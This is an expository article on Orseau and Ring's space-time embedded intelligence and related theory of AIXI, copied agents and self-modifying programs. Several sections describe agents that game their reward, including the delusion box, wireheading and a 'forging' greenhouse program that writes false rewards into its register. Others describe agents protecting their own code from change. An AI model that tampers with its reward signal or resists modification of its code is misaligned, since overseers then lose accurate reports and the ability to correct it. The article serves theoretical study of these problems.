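# Space-time embedded intelligence and the problem of copied agents

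## How standard theory separates an agent from its world

Space-time embedded intelligence is a mathematical measure of intelligence for agents that are part of the world they act in. Laurent Orseau, then at AgroParisTech in Paris, and Mark Ring, then at IDSIA, an AI institute in Lugano, proposed it in their 2012 paper *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence*. In the proposal, an agent starts as a block of bits in some memory, and the world around that memory computes what happens to the bits. People often copy blocks of bits, and when there are two copies of an agent, it is unclear whose successes and failures the measure should count.

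The theory that Orseau and Ring started from does not have the problem of copied agents, because it places the agent outside the world. They kept most of its vocabulary, though, and the problem is easiest to see by starting with that theory.

### Actions, percepts and rewards

Reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning from reward, describes an agent and its environment as two systems that take turns. The agent sends an action, and the environment sends back a percept. A percept consists of an observation and a reward, which is a number that indicates how good the agent's situation is. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006) gives a toy example with four percepts: "cold" comes with a reward of 0, "warm" with 1, "hot" with 0.3 and "roasting" with 0. The agent isn't told to stay warm, so it has to work that out from the rewards.

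The history is the record of all actions and percepts so far. A policy is a rule that takes the history and returns the next action, or a probability for each possible action. The environment is a similar rule that takes the history and the latest action and returns a probability for each possible next percept. Multiplying the probabilities from the policy and the environment step by step gives a probability for every course the interaction could take.

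To score a policy one also has to decide how much the future counts. Legg and Hutter show why with an environment that pays back the agent's action as its reward, so that playing 1 earns 1 and playing 0 earns 0. One agent tosses a fair coin forever. Another plays 0 for a hundred steps, then 1 until step 5,000, then tosses a coin as well. After 100 steps the coin-tosser leads by about 50 to nothing, and after 5,000 it trails by about 2,500 to 4,900. The usual remedy is to give each time step a weight γ and to take the expected weighted sum of rewards:

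V(π, μ) = E[γ₁r₁ + γ₂r₂ + γ₃r₃ + …]

Here π is the policy, μ the environment, rₖ the reward at step k, and E the average over all histories that π and μ could produce together. Orseau and Ring call the weights a horizon function. The weights add up to 1, so the total stays finite even if the interaction never ends.

The sum can also start after a given history h. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (Leike, 2016) defines the value of a policy at that point as the weighted reward still to come, rescaled and averaged over the histories that begin with h. An agent needs this version when it already has a history and must choose what to do next.

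### The universal measure and its best agent

Legg and Hutter wanted one number for an agent's intelligence, which they describe informally as its "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their range is as wide as they could make it. It takes in every environment that a computer could simulate, provided that the total reward on offer never exceeds 1 (this condition does the work of the weights γ). An agent's universal intelligence is then

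Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all those environments. K(μ) is the description length of μ, also known as its Kolmogorov complexity: the length in bits of the shortest program that computes μ on some fixed universal computer. Each further bit halves the weight. An environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much.

The weighting is a form of Occam's razor. Legg and Hutter illustrate it with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, which most people would continue with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58, but it takes longer to write down. Agents that assume the simpler pattern do better on this measure on average. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, does very badly because it excels in one fairly complicated environment and can do nothing in the rest. Legg and Hutter concede that nobody can calculate the score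 exactly, since description length is uncomputable, and that the ranking of agents can shift with the choice of universal computer.

AIXI is the agent with the highest possible score. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) defines it in one line. At each step, AIXI considers every program that would have turned its past actions into its past percepts, and weights each one by 2 to the power of minus its length. It then looks ahead to the end of its life, alternately choosing the best action and averaging over the percepts that might follow, and takes the first action of the best plan. AIXI learns by discarding programs that fail to match a new percept. No real computer can carry out this calculation, but *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg, Hutter and Orseau, still treats AIXI as the best-understood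 theoretical limit of machine intelligence.

AIXI's definition ignores how much computation thinking takes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian asked instead for the best program that a given machine can run, a property they call bounded optimality. Their machine runs its program one time step at a time, whether or not the program has reached a decision, so a program that thinks for too long fails to act. An ordinary computer therefore cannot play perfect chess under tournament rules, because the program that would find the perfect move would lose on time. But a computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold only a finite number of programs (2 to the power of about 67 million), so at least one of them has the best expected results against a given population of opponents and is bounded-optimal. However, the machine is a fixed part of the definition, so nothing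 that happens in the environment can break it, slow it down or rewrite its program.

### Where the separation lies

In each of these definitions, one process computes the agent, another computes the environment, and only actions and percepts pass between them. Leike calls this the dualistic model. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses buttons and does not suspect that the game is simulating him. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) makes the same comparison. Its player, Alexei, can hold whole games in his head and never has to think about himself. The paper contrasts him with Emmy, who lives inside the world she is trying to change.

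Orseau and Ring conclude that an agent of Alexei's kind is immortal. Orseau qualified this conclusion in a 2013 interview, *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Even a standard agent can foresee that an anvil will crush its body, since its sensors and limbs belong to the environment and it will receive no more rewards without them. But it cannot foresee damage to the process that picks its actions, because that process has no location in the environment.

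For the same reason, nothing in the environment can copy the agent. The environment may contain a program that computes the same policy, but that program is just another object there. Its percepts and rewards do not enter V(π, μ) unless they affect the percepts and rewards that the one agent outside receives. This reading fits Hutter's brief remark that he expects AIXI would make clones if it believed them useful for its own goals, which makes a clone a kind of tool. Strictly, AIXI cannot consider a second AIXI, because all its hypotheses are computable worlds and, as Genewein and colleagues note, AIXI is not computable.

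More recent theory has loosened the separation. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends AIXI to an agent that predicts its own actions along with its percepts, as parts of a single universe. The agent can use what it knows about itself to predict similar agents. Its history is still a single sequence of actions and percepts.

Actual software does not guarantee a single sequence. Genewein and colleagues count it as an advantage of digital systems that people can copy them with their memory state, and can start, halt and resume instances as needed. Orseau himself asked in the MIRI interview how anyone could identify a machine as one agent if it can duplicate itself and spread over many computers and robots.

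### A program copied overnight

A small case makes the difficulty exact. Neither the case nor its arithmetic comes from the papers above.

A program runs on an office computer. On Monday evening, with history h, it must choose between two actions, *keep* and *share*, before the computer shuts down. It knows that a technician will copy it and its memory onto a new computer overnight, and that both computers will start up on Tuesday. If it chooses *keep*, the old computer will deliver a reward of 1 on Tuesday and the new computer 0. If it chooses *share*, each computer will deliver 0.6. Only Tuesday's reward counts.

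The program has complete information about what will happen on either machine. But the formula for value requires a single reward at the next step, and on Tuesday there are two. To calculate a value, someone has to supply an environment in the form of a rule that gives probabilities for one next percept after h, and several such rules fit the facts.

| Percept that the agent receives on Tuesday | Value of *keep* | Value of *share* | Better choice |
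|---|---|---|---|
| The old computer's | 1 | 0.6 | *keep* |
| The new computer's | 0 | 0.6 | *share* |
| Either one, with probability one half | 0.5 | 0.6 | *share* |

All these environments are identical up to Monday evening, so no experience from before the copying can favour one of them. They also describe the same office, technician and two rewards. They differ only in which Tuesday they attach to Monday's agent, and the formula takes that as an input. Copying causes a problem only for the value, which is a sum along a single history. The policy still works, because two computers can apply one rule to two different histories.

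Waiting until Tuesday does not settle for whose sake the program should have chosen on Monday. If it chose *keep*, the copy on the old computer receives 1 and rules out the environment that passes on the new computer's percepts. The copy on the new computer receives 0 and rules out the environment that passes on the old computer's percepts. Each copy has learned only which computer it is on.

AIXI's weights would always tip the balance one way or the other, but this does not seem to solve the problem, because the result would depend on how many bits it takes to single out one computer's percepts instead of the other's. That number could depend on something as trivial as the order in which a simulation of the office lists its machines. It is hard to see why that order should affect what Monday's program does.

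Suppose that on Monday the program wants the reward of 1 to go to *itself*. A full description of Tuesday lists a 1 on the old computer and a 0 on the new one, but doesn't identify either as "me". The program's preference is indexical, meaning that it is about what happens to "me", "here" or "now", and a description of the world without those words does not capture it. Reward maximisation in the standard framework is also an indexical preference, but this goes unnoticed as long as there is only one stream of percepts.

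Self-location is the question of which place in the world an agent occupies when its evidence is consistent with several. It concerns the agent's beliefs, not its preferences. When the copies start up on Tuesday, before any new percept arrives, their memories are identical. Each may know everything about the office and still not know which computer it is running on. Alexei cannot face this question because he occupies no place in his game.

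A designer might try to avoid the word "me" by defining reward in terms of hardware. A program that maximises reward has to read it from some memory location, its reward register. Legg and Hutter come close to this idea when they remark that reward is, strictly speaking, an interpretation of the environment's state, and that the most accurate framework would have a separate goal system do the interpreting. Before the program is copied, "my reward" and "the number in the reward register" refer to the same thing. Afterwards there are two registers, and the designer has to say whether the original program was trying to maximise the number in the old one, the new one or some combination of them. Orseau and Ring later removed the separation between agent and world, and Orseau then turned several possible answers into formal definitions of a copied agent's future.

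## Moving the agent's code, memory and computation into the environment

Orseau and Ring removed the separation between agent and world in stages. They began with an agent outside the world that can rewrite its own program. Then they let the environment overwrite the program, and finally they let the environment run it. The formula for value gets shorter because the environment takes over everything the agent used to do.

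A greenhouse example, which is not from the paper, illustrates what each change does. A computer controls the heater, and a designer has two candidate programs for it. The *quick* program uses a rule of thumb and gets the temperature right in 70% of time steps. The *thorough* program first simulates the whole greenhouse, and from then on it always gets the temperature right. But the simulation takes all the computing the computer can do in two and a half time steps, and the heater stays off until it finishes, which leaves the greenhouse too cold. A time step has a utility of 1 if the temperature is right and 0 otherwise. Four steps count, each with a weight of a quarter.

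### An agent that writes its own successor

Orseau and Ring combine Legg and Hutter's measure with bounded optimality by giving the agent its own computer, outside the environment, with limited time and memory. The agent's program may use at most T computation steps per interaction and at most L bits for its code and working data combined. In each interaction, it receives the latest percept and must output an action aₜ and the program πₜ₊₁ that will run next. If it exceeds either limit, default values replace its output.

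The program receives only the latest percept, not the whole history, so it has to write whatever it will need later into its successor, which is the same operation it uses to rewrite itself. The successor may be the same program, the same program with a note of the latest percept added, or something completely different.

The value of running program πₜ after history h is

V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, πₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · ρ(oₜ | h, aₜ) · [γₜ u(h⁺) + V(πₜ₊₁, h⁺)]

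The sum runs over every possible action, successor and percept. The factor πₜ(…) is the probability that the current program, after receiving the percept oₜ₋₁, outputs this action and this successor. The factor ρ(…) is the probability that the environment responds with the percept oₜ, and h⁺ is the history with the new action and percept added. The square brackets contain the utility of h⁺, multiplied by the weight of this time step, plus the value of continuing from h⁺ with the successor. The utility function u replaces the reward and assigns each history a number between 0 and 1.

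The best agent is the initial program π₁ within the limits that has the highest value when the history is empty. Finding this program is an uncomputable problem, but if someone did find it, it would run on the given computer like any other.

The environment distribution ρ can represent the real world or a model of it. Orseau and Ring prefer to think of ρ as a mixture of all computable environments, biased by everything people know about the true one, since nobody is certain what the true environment is.

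In the greenhouse, suppose T allows one time step's worth of computing, and by default the heater stays off and the program stays the same. The thorough program then never finishes its simulation and scores 0, while the quick program averages 0.7. A better version of the thorough program would store the unfinished simulation in its successor, finish in the third step and score 0.5.

A gardener could smash the heater, but nothing in the greenhouse can damage either program's code, because ρ depends on the actions and percepts so far and not on the programs themselves.

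### Letting the environment overwrite the program

Two papers from 2011 had already placed the agent's code in the environment. The agent in *Self-modification and mortality in artificial agents* (Orseau and Ring, 2011) resembles AIXI but can modify its own code, which the environment can read but not change. The paper examines whether various kinds of agent would accept a "Simpleton Gambit", an opportunity to modify themselves to their own detriment. Such an agent is mortal in the sense that it can turn itself into something that no longer optimises its utility function.

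In a companion paper, *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau let the environment write to the agent's code as well as read it. (The 2012 paper describes the code in the mortality paper as both readable and modifiable, but the mortality paper's abstract and the companion paper's summary of it both describe it as read-only.) One of their environments deletes the agent's program for one step whenever the agent chooses action 0, then restores it. An agent whose only goal is to keep its original code never chooses action 0 again once it considers such an environment probable enough, so it would never find out if the action had become harmless.

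Ring and Orseau also consider a reinforcement learner that can alter its own inputs. It sets its reward to the maximum at every step, so only losing its code can reduce its reward. In their simplified case, the best reinforcement learner therefore behaves exactly like the agent that only tries to survive.

Although these agents keep their code in the environment, an infinitely fast device outside it still executes the code. The 2012 paper starts from the same arrangement, which it calls space embedding, and applies it to the agent's memory as well as its code. (In another paper of that year, *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring study what happens when only the memory is in the environment.) At each step the program proposes a successor, π′ₜ₊₁, and the environment determines which program πₜ₊₁ actually runs next:

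V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(aₜ, π′ₜ₊₁ | oₜ₋₁) · ρ(oₜ, πₜ₊₁ | h, aₜ, π′ₜ₊₁) · [γₜ u(h⁺) + V(πₜ₊₁, h⁺)]

The two programs may be identical, as they usually are when a computer saves a file, but the environment may also corrupt the proposal or replace it with something unrelated. The limits T and L do not apply at this stage. The outside device returns results immediately, however long the calculation is, so it could even run AIXI.

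The thorough program now scores 1, because its simulation takes no time. But if a gardener deletes unfamiliar code at the end of the first step, the thorough program scores only 0.25. The designer should then choose the quick program, provided the gardener would leave it alone. In the earlier formula, the gardener could not affect the score this way.

Orseau and Ring point out that a space-embedded agent can in principle predict changes to its own code. Because its programmers are part of the environment, it might foresee that they will give it new sensors or a more efficient algorithm. AIXI cannot predict such changes, and neither can the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself when it has proved that the new version is better. A Gödel machine could be extended to let outsiders submit new code with a proof, but this would cover only changes that the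 machine had checked and accepted.

### Why no reinforcement learner is best everywhere

Orseau and Ring remark that once the environment contains the agent's code, no reinforcement learner does as well in the long run as every other agent in all environments. For any agent π, they construct an environment that gives a reward of 0 at every step if the agent's code is π, and 1 at every step otherwise. Every other agent therefore does better than π in that environment.

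The agent's behaviour does not affect the result. A program that takes exactly the same actions as π and differs from it only in a comment receives the maximum reward. An environment whose only input is the agent's actions could not distinguish the two programs.

Part of this would hold without embedding, although Orseau and Ring do not ask how much. A standard agent cannot be best everywhere either. For example, there are two ordinary environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 0 leads to a reward of 1 forever and action 1 leads to no reward, and in the other it is the reverse. An agent that always starts with action 0 does badly in the second environment, an agent that always starts with action 1 does badly in the first, and an agent that tosses a coin risks failure in both. With embedding, an environment can also penalise an agent for being a particular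 program, and then no amount of caution or learning helps.

Despite this construction, we can still rank programs by their average score over many environments. An environment that singles out π must contain enough information to identify π, so it cannot be much simpler than π. If the weights in ρ fall with description length, as they do in Legg and Hutter's measure, an environment that penalises one long, intricate program has very little weight. This argument is not in the paper either, but it may explain why Orseau and Ring mention the result in passing and continue with the derivation.

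### Letting the environment run the program

In the space-embedded formula, actions and percepts have become redundant. The environment can write to the program's memory, so it can leave a percept there, and the program can leave an action in the same place for the environment to read. Orseau and Ring therefore drop the two separate channels and keep one block of memory. At step t the block contains πₜ. The program changes the contents to π′ₜ, and the environment then changes them to πₜ₊₁:

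V(πₜ, h) = Σ πₜ(π′ₜ) · ρ(πₜ₊₁ | h, πₜ, π′ₜ) · [γₜ u(h⁺) + V(πₜ₊₁, h⁺)]

The history now consists of successive contents of the block. Only the factor πₜ(π′ₜ) still refers to a calculation outside the environment.

To remove it, they replace it with a probability ρ′(π′ₜ | h, πₜ), which says how likely the environment is to produce π′ₜ when it runs the bits πₜ itself. The environment now carries out both halves of the step, from πₜ to π′ₜ and from π′ₜ to πₜ₊₁, so there is no reason to record the halfway point. Orseau and Ring merge the two probabilities into one, call it ρ again, and arrive at the value of a space-time-embedded agent:

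V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)]

The sum runs over everything that πₜ could be. The best agent, π\*, is the initial program of at most L bits with the highest value:

π\* = argmax V(π₁), over all π₁ of length at most L

*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) describes the result as a sequence of agents instead of a history of actions and percepts. At each step, the environment may produce a new program and new hardware to run it on. But after the first step, πₜ need not be a program. Orseau and Ring allow it to be any part of the environment that the utility function reads, so π₂, π₃ and so on are better thought of as the state of that part at each step. In the greenhouse, that part has to include a thermometer, or the utility function would have no temperature to score.

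The recursion is easier to read when written out:

V(π₁) = E[γ₂ u(π₁π₂) + γ₃ u(π₁π₂π₃) + γ₄ u(π₁π₂π₃π₄) + …]

E is the average over all the histories that could follow π₁, each weighted by its probability under ρ. Leuenberger (2014), in *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind*, also writes the value as an expected weighted sum. He simplifies it by letting the utility depend only on the latest πₜ, whereas in Orseau and Ring's version it can depend on the whole history. He takes πₜ to be a detailed description of a person's brain, including how much pleasure or suffering is present in it at that moment.

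The recursion first counts the utility of the history π₁π₂, after the environment has had a step to run, ignore or destroy the initial program, so the program's contents add no utility by themselves.

### The limits on time and length

An explicit time limit is now unnecessary because the environment determines how much computation the program gets. A slow program loses the utility it would have gained by acting sooner, and V already includes that loss. In the greenhouse, the thorough program runs on a real computer and finishes in the third step, so it scores 0.5 against the quick program's 0.7. If ten steps counted equally instead of four, it would still miss two but would win with 0.8.

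The program may also be able to change how much computation it gets. Orseau and Ring count it as an advantage of the model that the agent's actions can improve both its policy and the physical device that runs it. A greenhouse program with a network connection and a budget might order a faster processor. Under bounded optimality, a program can make better use of its machine but cannot replace it.

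The length limit L remains, but only for the initial program, π₁. Orseau and Ring say that without it, the best initial program might be infinitely long, since nothing is yet known about the environment at the start. Presumably this is because a longer program can hold the right response to one more possible world, so there may always be a longer program that scores slightly higher. With a limit, there are finitely many candidates, so at least one of them has the highest value. Orseau and Ring interpret L as the number of bits the programmers are prepared to write.

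From the second step on, the environment determines the program's length. A program that starts at a thousand bits may download a library, fill a disk, spread to other machines or lose half its code. Hibbard, who argues that theories of AI should cover only finite worlds, notes that a finite environment would make the length limit unnecessary even at the first step, because it would have no room for an infinite program.

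### A tape for the agent

Orseau and Ring suggest picturing the environment as a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine reads and writes symbols on a tape, one cell at a time, and a fixed table of rules determines what it writes and where it moves next. Their machine has several tapes, one of which holds the agent. The environment uses that tape like any other part of its working memory. The heads that read and write the tapes can move independently, and the agent has no processor of its own and no special connection to the rest of the machine.

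Space-time embedding differs from the setup in many reinforcement learning experiments, where one computer runs the agent and a simulated world as two programs that exchange actions and percepts. In that setup the agent is outside the simulated world, because nothing in the simulation can alter its code. Orseau and Ring say that sharing a computer is not enough and that the environment must compute the agent. On their machine, the rules that move the environment from one state to the next also run the agent.

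A string of bits is a program only if something runs it. The quick program controls a heater when it is written to the right place in a computer's memory. The same bits on a disk in a drawer do nothing, and ρ assigns them a very different future. So V(π₁) measures a program together with the place where the designer puts it. The formula has no separate symbol for that place because ρ already includes it.

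The tape is one part of the machine's internal state, which fits the intuition that agents have no special status in the physical world. Orseau and Ring say this model extends easily to several agents.

### A choice made once

AIXI's formula has a choice at every step, whereas the space-time-embedded formula has only the choice of π₁, and everything after it is an average. Orseau posed the same problem in the MIRI interview when he asked how best to set the initial bits in a block of memory on some computer or robot in a realistic environment.

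A designer makes that choice before the program runs. Later the program may compare two heater settings and select one, but the environment computes this selection from the bits, as it does everything else that happens in the greenhouse. Orseau and Ring accept this consequence and write that genuine choice belongs only to the processes that define the initial program, such as its programmers.

They add that the programmers are part of the environment too, so the agent is ultimately a product of the environment's initial conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, a difficulty they do not discuss. If ρ describes a world that includes the programmers, it already assigns a probability to their writing each possible π₁. To rank the candidates, one has to set those probabilities aside and ask what would happen if the block held a different string of bits. The formula does this by taking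 π₁ as given, which leaves out the programmers' deliberation.

The maximisation happens outside the program, so the program need not maximise anything or contain the formula for V or the utility function. The quick program contains only a rule of thumb, yet it is the best agent in the four-step greenhouse if the designer has no other candidates.

Orseau and Ring use the same feature to avoid a problem of self-reference. An embedded agent changes its environment when it calculates the consequences of its actions. If the computer is inside the greenhouse, running a long simulation gives off heat and changes the temperature it is meant to predict. A theory of how the agent should reason would have to include a way to allow for this. Their theory only scores each initial program by what would follow from it. The highest-scoring program will take account of itself to whatever extent is useful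 in its environment. This defines the best program but does not help a designer write it.

### Whether the agent disappears

The theory no longer has actions and percepts. In the MIRI interview, Orseau reported that some people find the framework too general, particularly if the block of bits need not be on a computer, and think it loses the essence of agency, which is to deal with inputs and outputs. He replied that a framework with inputs and outputs is no better at excluding things that are not agents, because it allows for a stone, which gives the same output whatever its input. He added that the real world has no fixed inputs and outputs either, which is the point of his question about a machine that duplicates itself. If that makes the framework hard to work with, he said, the difficulty comes from the real world.

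The point about stones is correct but does not fully answer the objection. Legg and Hutter's measure also assigns a score to a stone, which is low because a constant output fails in most environments. Under Orseau and Ring's measure, a stone's score depends on the utility function and on ρ. Suppose the utility is 1 as long as a certain block of memory stays the same, and nothing in the environment ever disturbs the block. Then a block that does nothing gets the highest possible score. It would be odd to call this block intelligent, so the formula measures intelligence only when the utility function and the environment make success difficult.

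Wyeth and Hutter grant that the proposal seems to capture all the problems of embeddedness, but they are not convinced that it is a useful theory of intelligence, because it assumes so little. Hibbard calls the framework elegant and says it can express any way of embedding an agent, but he objects that it has no account of observations and therefore no method for working out ρ from them. Orseau and Ring concede that for specialised AI their definition may be a step backwards from bounded optimality, since it hides the exchange between agent and environment and makes it harder to reason about what the agent does.

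Later work suggests that an agent inside the environment can still have inputs and outputs. *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) starts with an environment that can carry out any computation and whose state is spread over many cells, as in Conway's Game of Life. The same rule determines each cell's next value from a finite set of cells around it. Knowing a finite region and a finite boundary around it is therefore enough to predict what the region will contain after a given number of steps.

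They define an embedded agent by its internal state, which occupies one such region, and by other cells that hold its inputs and outputs. One function produces the output from the input and the internal state, and another updates the internal state. They prove that if the input cells are exactly the region's boundary for some number of steps, the region is equivalent to a standard agent, meaning a policy with a memory that acts on an environment it can only partly observe. The agent's capacity cannot exceed the size of its region, so there are always some patterns of behaviour it cannot produce.

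This is a better answer to the objection than the stones, because it shows that an agent computed by its environment can still have inputs and outputs in the ordinary sense. But the theorem applies to a region that someone has already marked out as the agent, and it provides no way to choose that region. The region is also a fixed set of cells, so it doesn't move with a program that moves to another computer. Lewandowski and colleagues do not discuss copying, but if the environment copied the agent's state into a second region with the same kind of boundary, their theorem would apply to each region separately, giving two agents, each with its own inputs and outputs.

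## Valuing a history of the world instead of the agent's percepts

Lewandowski and colleagues' agent stays within one marked-out region, but in Orseau and Ring's formula the designer marks out the agent only once, when writing the initial program. From the second step on, π₂, π₃ and so on are whatever the utility function reads. Orseau and Ring describe this as a window onto the environment, and they concede that continuing to call its contents π may be misleading.

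The designer sets the size of the window by choosing what ρ assigns probabilities to, because the utility function takes only ρ's output as input. The window may be the original block of memory, a larger region or the whole environment, but the initial program still has at most L bits. In the greenhouse, the window could be the computer's memory alone, or the memory plus the air and plants. A designer can therefore value the history of the entire world, but the framework does not require this.

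The size of the window also affects what ρ has to predict, although the paper does not discuss this. The formula derives the window's next state from its past states alone. If the window is small, a gardener on the way to the greenhouse appears in the calculation only as a probability that the memory will change. If the window is the whole environment, and the environment follows fixed rules, the only uncertainty is what surrounded the initial program.

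### A heart in the Game of Life

Orseau and Ring's example uses Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell stays alive if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes alive if exactly three are. Some patterns persist under this rule. A square of four live cells stays unchanged until something touches it. A glider, which has five live cells, returns to its original shape every four steps, having moved one cell diagonally.

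The agent begins as a square of √L by √L cells, so it holds L bits. The cells around it may be in any state, and there may be infinitely many of them. Orseau and Ring call one pattern within the agent its "heart". The utility is 1 while the heart keeps its pattern and 0 otherwise. Gliders from outside can destroy the heart, so the agent has to find ways to avoid them. Orseau and Ring suggest that if L is large enough, the best agent may have to learn about its surroundings and react to them intelligently.

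"Space-Time Embedded Intelligence" describes the best initial square as the one that maximises the expected number of steps for which the heart survives. This is exact only if all steps count equally up to some last step. Suppose the steps are weighted 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A square that keeps the heart alive for exactly three steps then scores 0.875. A square with an even chance of keeping it alive for ten steps or losing it at once scores just under 0.5, even though its heart survives for five steps on average.

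The heart and the rest of the agent may also drift away from their original cells. A utility function that read only those cells would then fall to 0 even if the heart were intact elsewhere. To follow the heart, the window has to cover everywhere the heart might go, and the utility function has to detect its pattern in any position. This raises the question of how to value two hearts.

In Orseau and Ring's second example, which has no heart, the utility function favours histories with as many live cells as possible in the entire environment. Since utilities must lie between 0 and 1, a designer would have to rescale the count, for instance by scoring n live cells as n/(n + 1). The best initial square might be one that sets off rapid growth and is overrun by it, because this utility function gives no special weight to the cells where the agent began.

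The online essay *Agency in Conway's Game of Life* asks whether someone who controls only a small region of the initial grid can make a particular state of the game arise after a given number of steps. It proposes that any pattern that achieves this is essentially an AI. If that is right, a utility function that does not refer to an agent could still select one. This is less plausible for a loose goal such as having many live cells, since some fairly simple known patterns grow without limit.

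### An agent that does not contain its goal

The quick greenhouse program could be the best agent without containing the utility function or, as Orseau and Ring note, the horizon function. By contrast, an agent's initial code in Ring and Orseau's 2011 paper is the text of a maximisation formula that includes the utility function and the time weights.

The Game of Life offers an even simpler example than the greenhouse, though the example is not from the paper. Small patterns called eaters can absorb a glider and then regain their shape. If gliders always arrive along the same diagonal, a square with a heart and one well-placed eater gets the highest possible score, even though no cell in the square represents a utility or a time weight.

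An agent can also contain a description of its goal and reason about it. Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, point out that a self-improving AI faces Orseau and Ring's choice whenever it decides what its next version should be. The agent they study has a formal definition of expected utility, and it rewrites itself only if it can prove that the result will be at least as good as a default action.

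Fallenstein and Soares show how such reasoning can fail. Suppose an agent wants a button pressed and does not care when. It reasons that if it waits, its next version will either press the button or have found a proof that the button will be pressed later, so waiting is safe. Every later version reasons the same way, and the button is never pressed. If the utility is 1 once someone has pressed the button and 0 before, Orseau and Ring's measure would give this program a score of 0, even though the program has an accurate definition of its goal.

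### The delusion box

A reinforcement learner's utility at each step is the reward in its latest percept. Ring and Orseau (2011) examine what happens when an agent can interfere with its percepts. They divide the environment into an inner environment and a "delusion box" that every observation passes through. One part of each action affects the inner environment, and the other is a program for the box. At first the box leaves observations unchanged. Ring and Orseau assume that the agent has explored enough to be as confident as necessary that the box exists, and they compare four agents that differ only in their utility and horizon functions.

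The reinforcement learner uses the box to set its reward to the maximum of 1 once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be its probability that the box exists, and r̄ the average reward it expects without using the box. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P·r̄ + (1 − P), which assumes the agent would get the maximum reward whenever there is no box. The agent will therefore use the box by the time P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, if it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will use the box by the time P exceeds 2/3.

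The goal-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 only once, when its observations indicate that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. It programs the box to produce the shortest sequence of observations that satisfies the goal. By Ring and Orseau's formula, if the real route takes ten steps and the fake one takes three, a probability above 1/128 that the box exists is enough for the agent to choose the fake one.

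The prediction-seeking agent gets a utility of 1 whenever it predicts its next observation correctly, so it uses the delusion box to make its observations predictable. The reinforcement learner has to replace only its reward, so Ring and Orseau compare it to a drug user who can still reason and receive information. The goal-seeking and prediction-seeking agents replace their observations, which blinds them to the world.

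The knowledge-seeking agent tries to rule out as many possible environments as it can by some distant step. It will not use the box consistently, because it learns nothing about the inner environment from observations it has programmed itself. In the MIRI interview, Orseau said that an agent can fake a reward but cannot fake new knowledge, since it already knows whatever it would put in. He also said that the 2011 agent works properly only in deterministic environments. In other environments, it may mistake noise for information and stare at a detuned television forever, which he said one could well call self-delusion. He was then finishing a paper with Tor Lattimore and Marcus Hutter on a version without this flaw.

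Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning*, attribute the difference to whether an agent values evidence or states. A chess program that maximises reward aims for its sensors to report a win, whereas one with a utility function over board positions aims to actually win. They compare this to Robert Nozick's experience machine, which gives people pleasant delusions and makes them useless to the real world. In their view, only the first kind of agent would enter the machine.

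Not every utility function over percepts leads to delusion. The knowledge-seeking agent mostly leaves the delusion box alone, even though its utility depends only on its actions and observations. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) argue more generally that if some fixed rule for choosing actions reliably performs the task, a designer can stop rewarding the agent once its record of actions and observations departs from that rule. They admit that this has little practical use, because it would usually be easier to program the rule directly.

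An agent outside the world can also have a utility function about the world. In *Model-based Utility Functions*, Hibbard (2011) proposes that the agent first infer a model of its environment from its actions and observations, then calculate utility from the model's states. In one of his examples, the environment has three hidden variables, each true or false. They usually cycle through seven combinations, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them takes the wrong value. The agent observes two of the variables and gets a utility of 1 if its action matches the third. It can also overwrite both observations, which is a simple delusion box.

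Hibbard proves that this agent will not overwrite its observations once it has learned the correct model. If it did, it would lose track of the errors in the cycle, and its guesses about the third variable would get worse. The argument depends on those errors because, as he notes, an agent with an accurate model of a deterministic environment no longer needs observations and loses nothing by falsifying them. He also says that his evidence consists of examples and does not cover a broad class of agents.

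### A reward register inside the window

Orseau and Ring's utility function reads states of the environment, so it might seem that a space-time-embedded agent has no reason to deceive itself. That depends on which states the function reads, as another version of the greenhouse shows. (The example and its numbers are not from the literature.)

Suppose a small circuit checks the thermometer and writes 1 into a reward register if the temperature is right and 0 otherwise. The designer considers a third program, called *forging*, which leaves the heater off and writes 1 into the register at every step. The window contains both the register and the air in the greenhouse, and the utility function may depend on either. As before, four steps count equally.

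| Initial program | Score if the utility function reads the register | Score if it reads the air temperature |
|---|---|---|
| *Quick* | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| *Thorough* | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| *Forging* | 1 | 0 |

In both columns, the environment computes all three programs, and ρ and the window are the same. Only the utility function differs, yet the forging program goes from best to worst. When the utility function reads the register, Orseau and Ring's measure gives the highest score to the same behaviour that the delusion box produces in a reinforcement learner.

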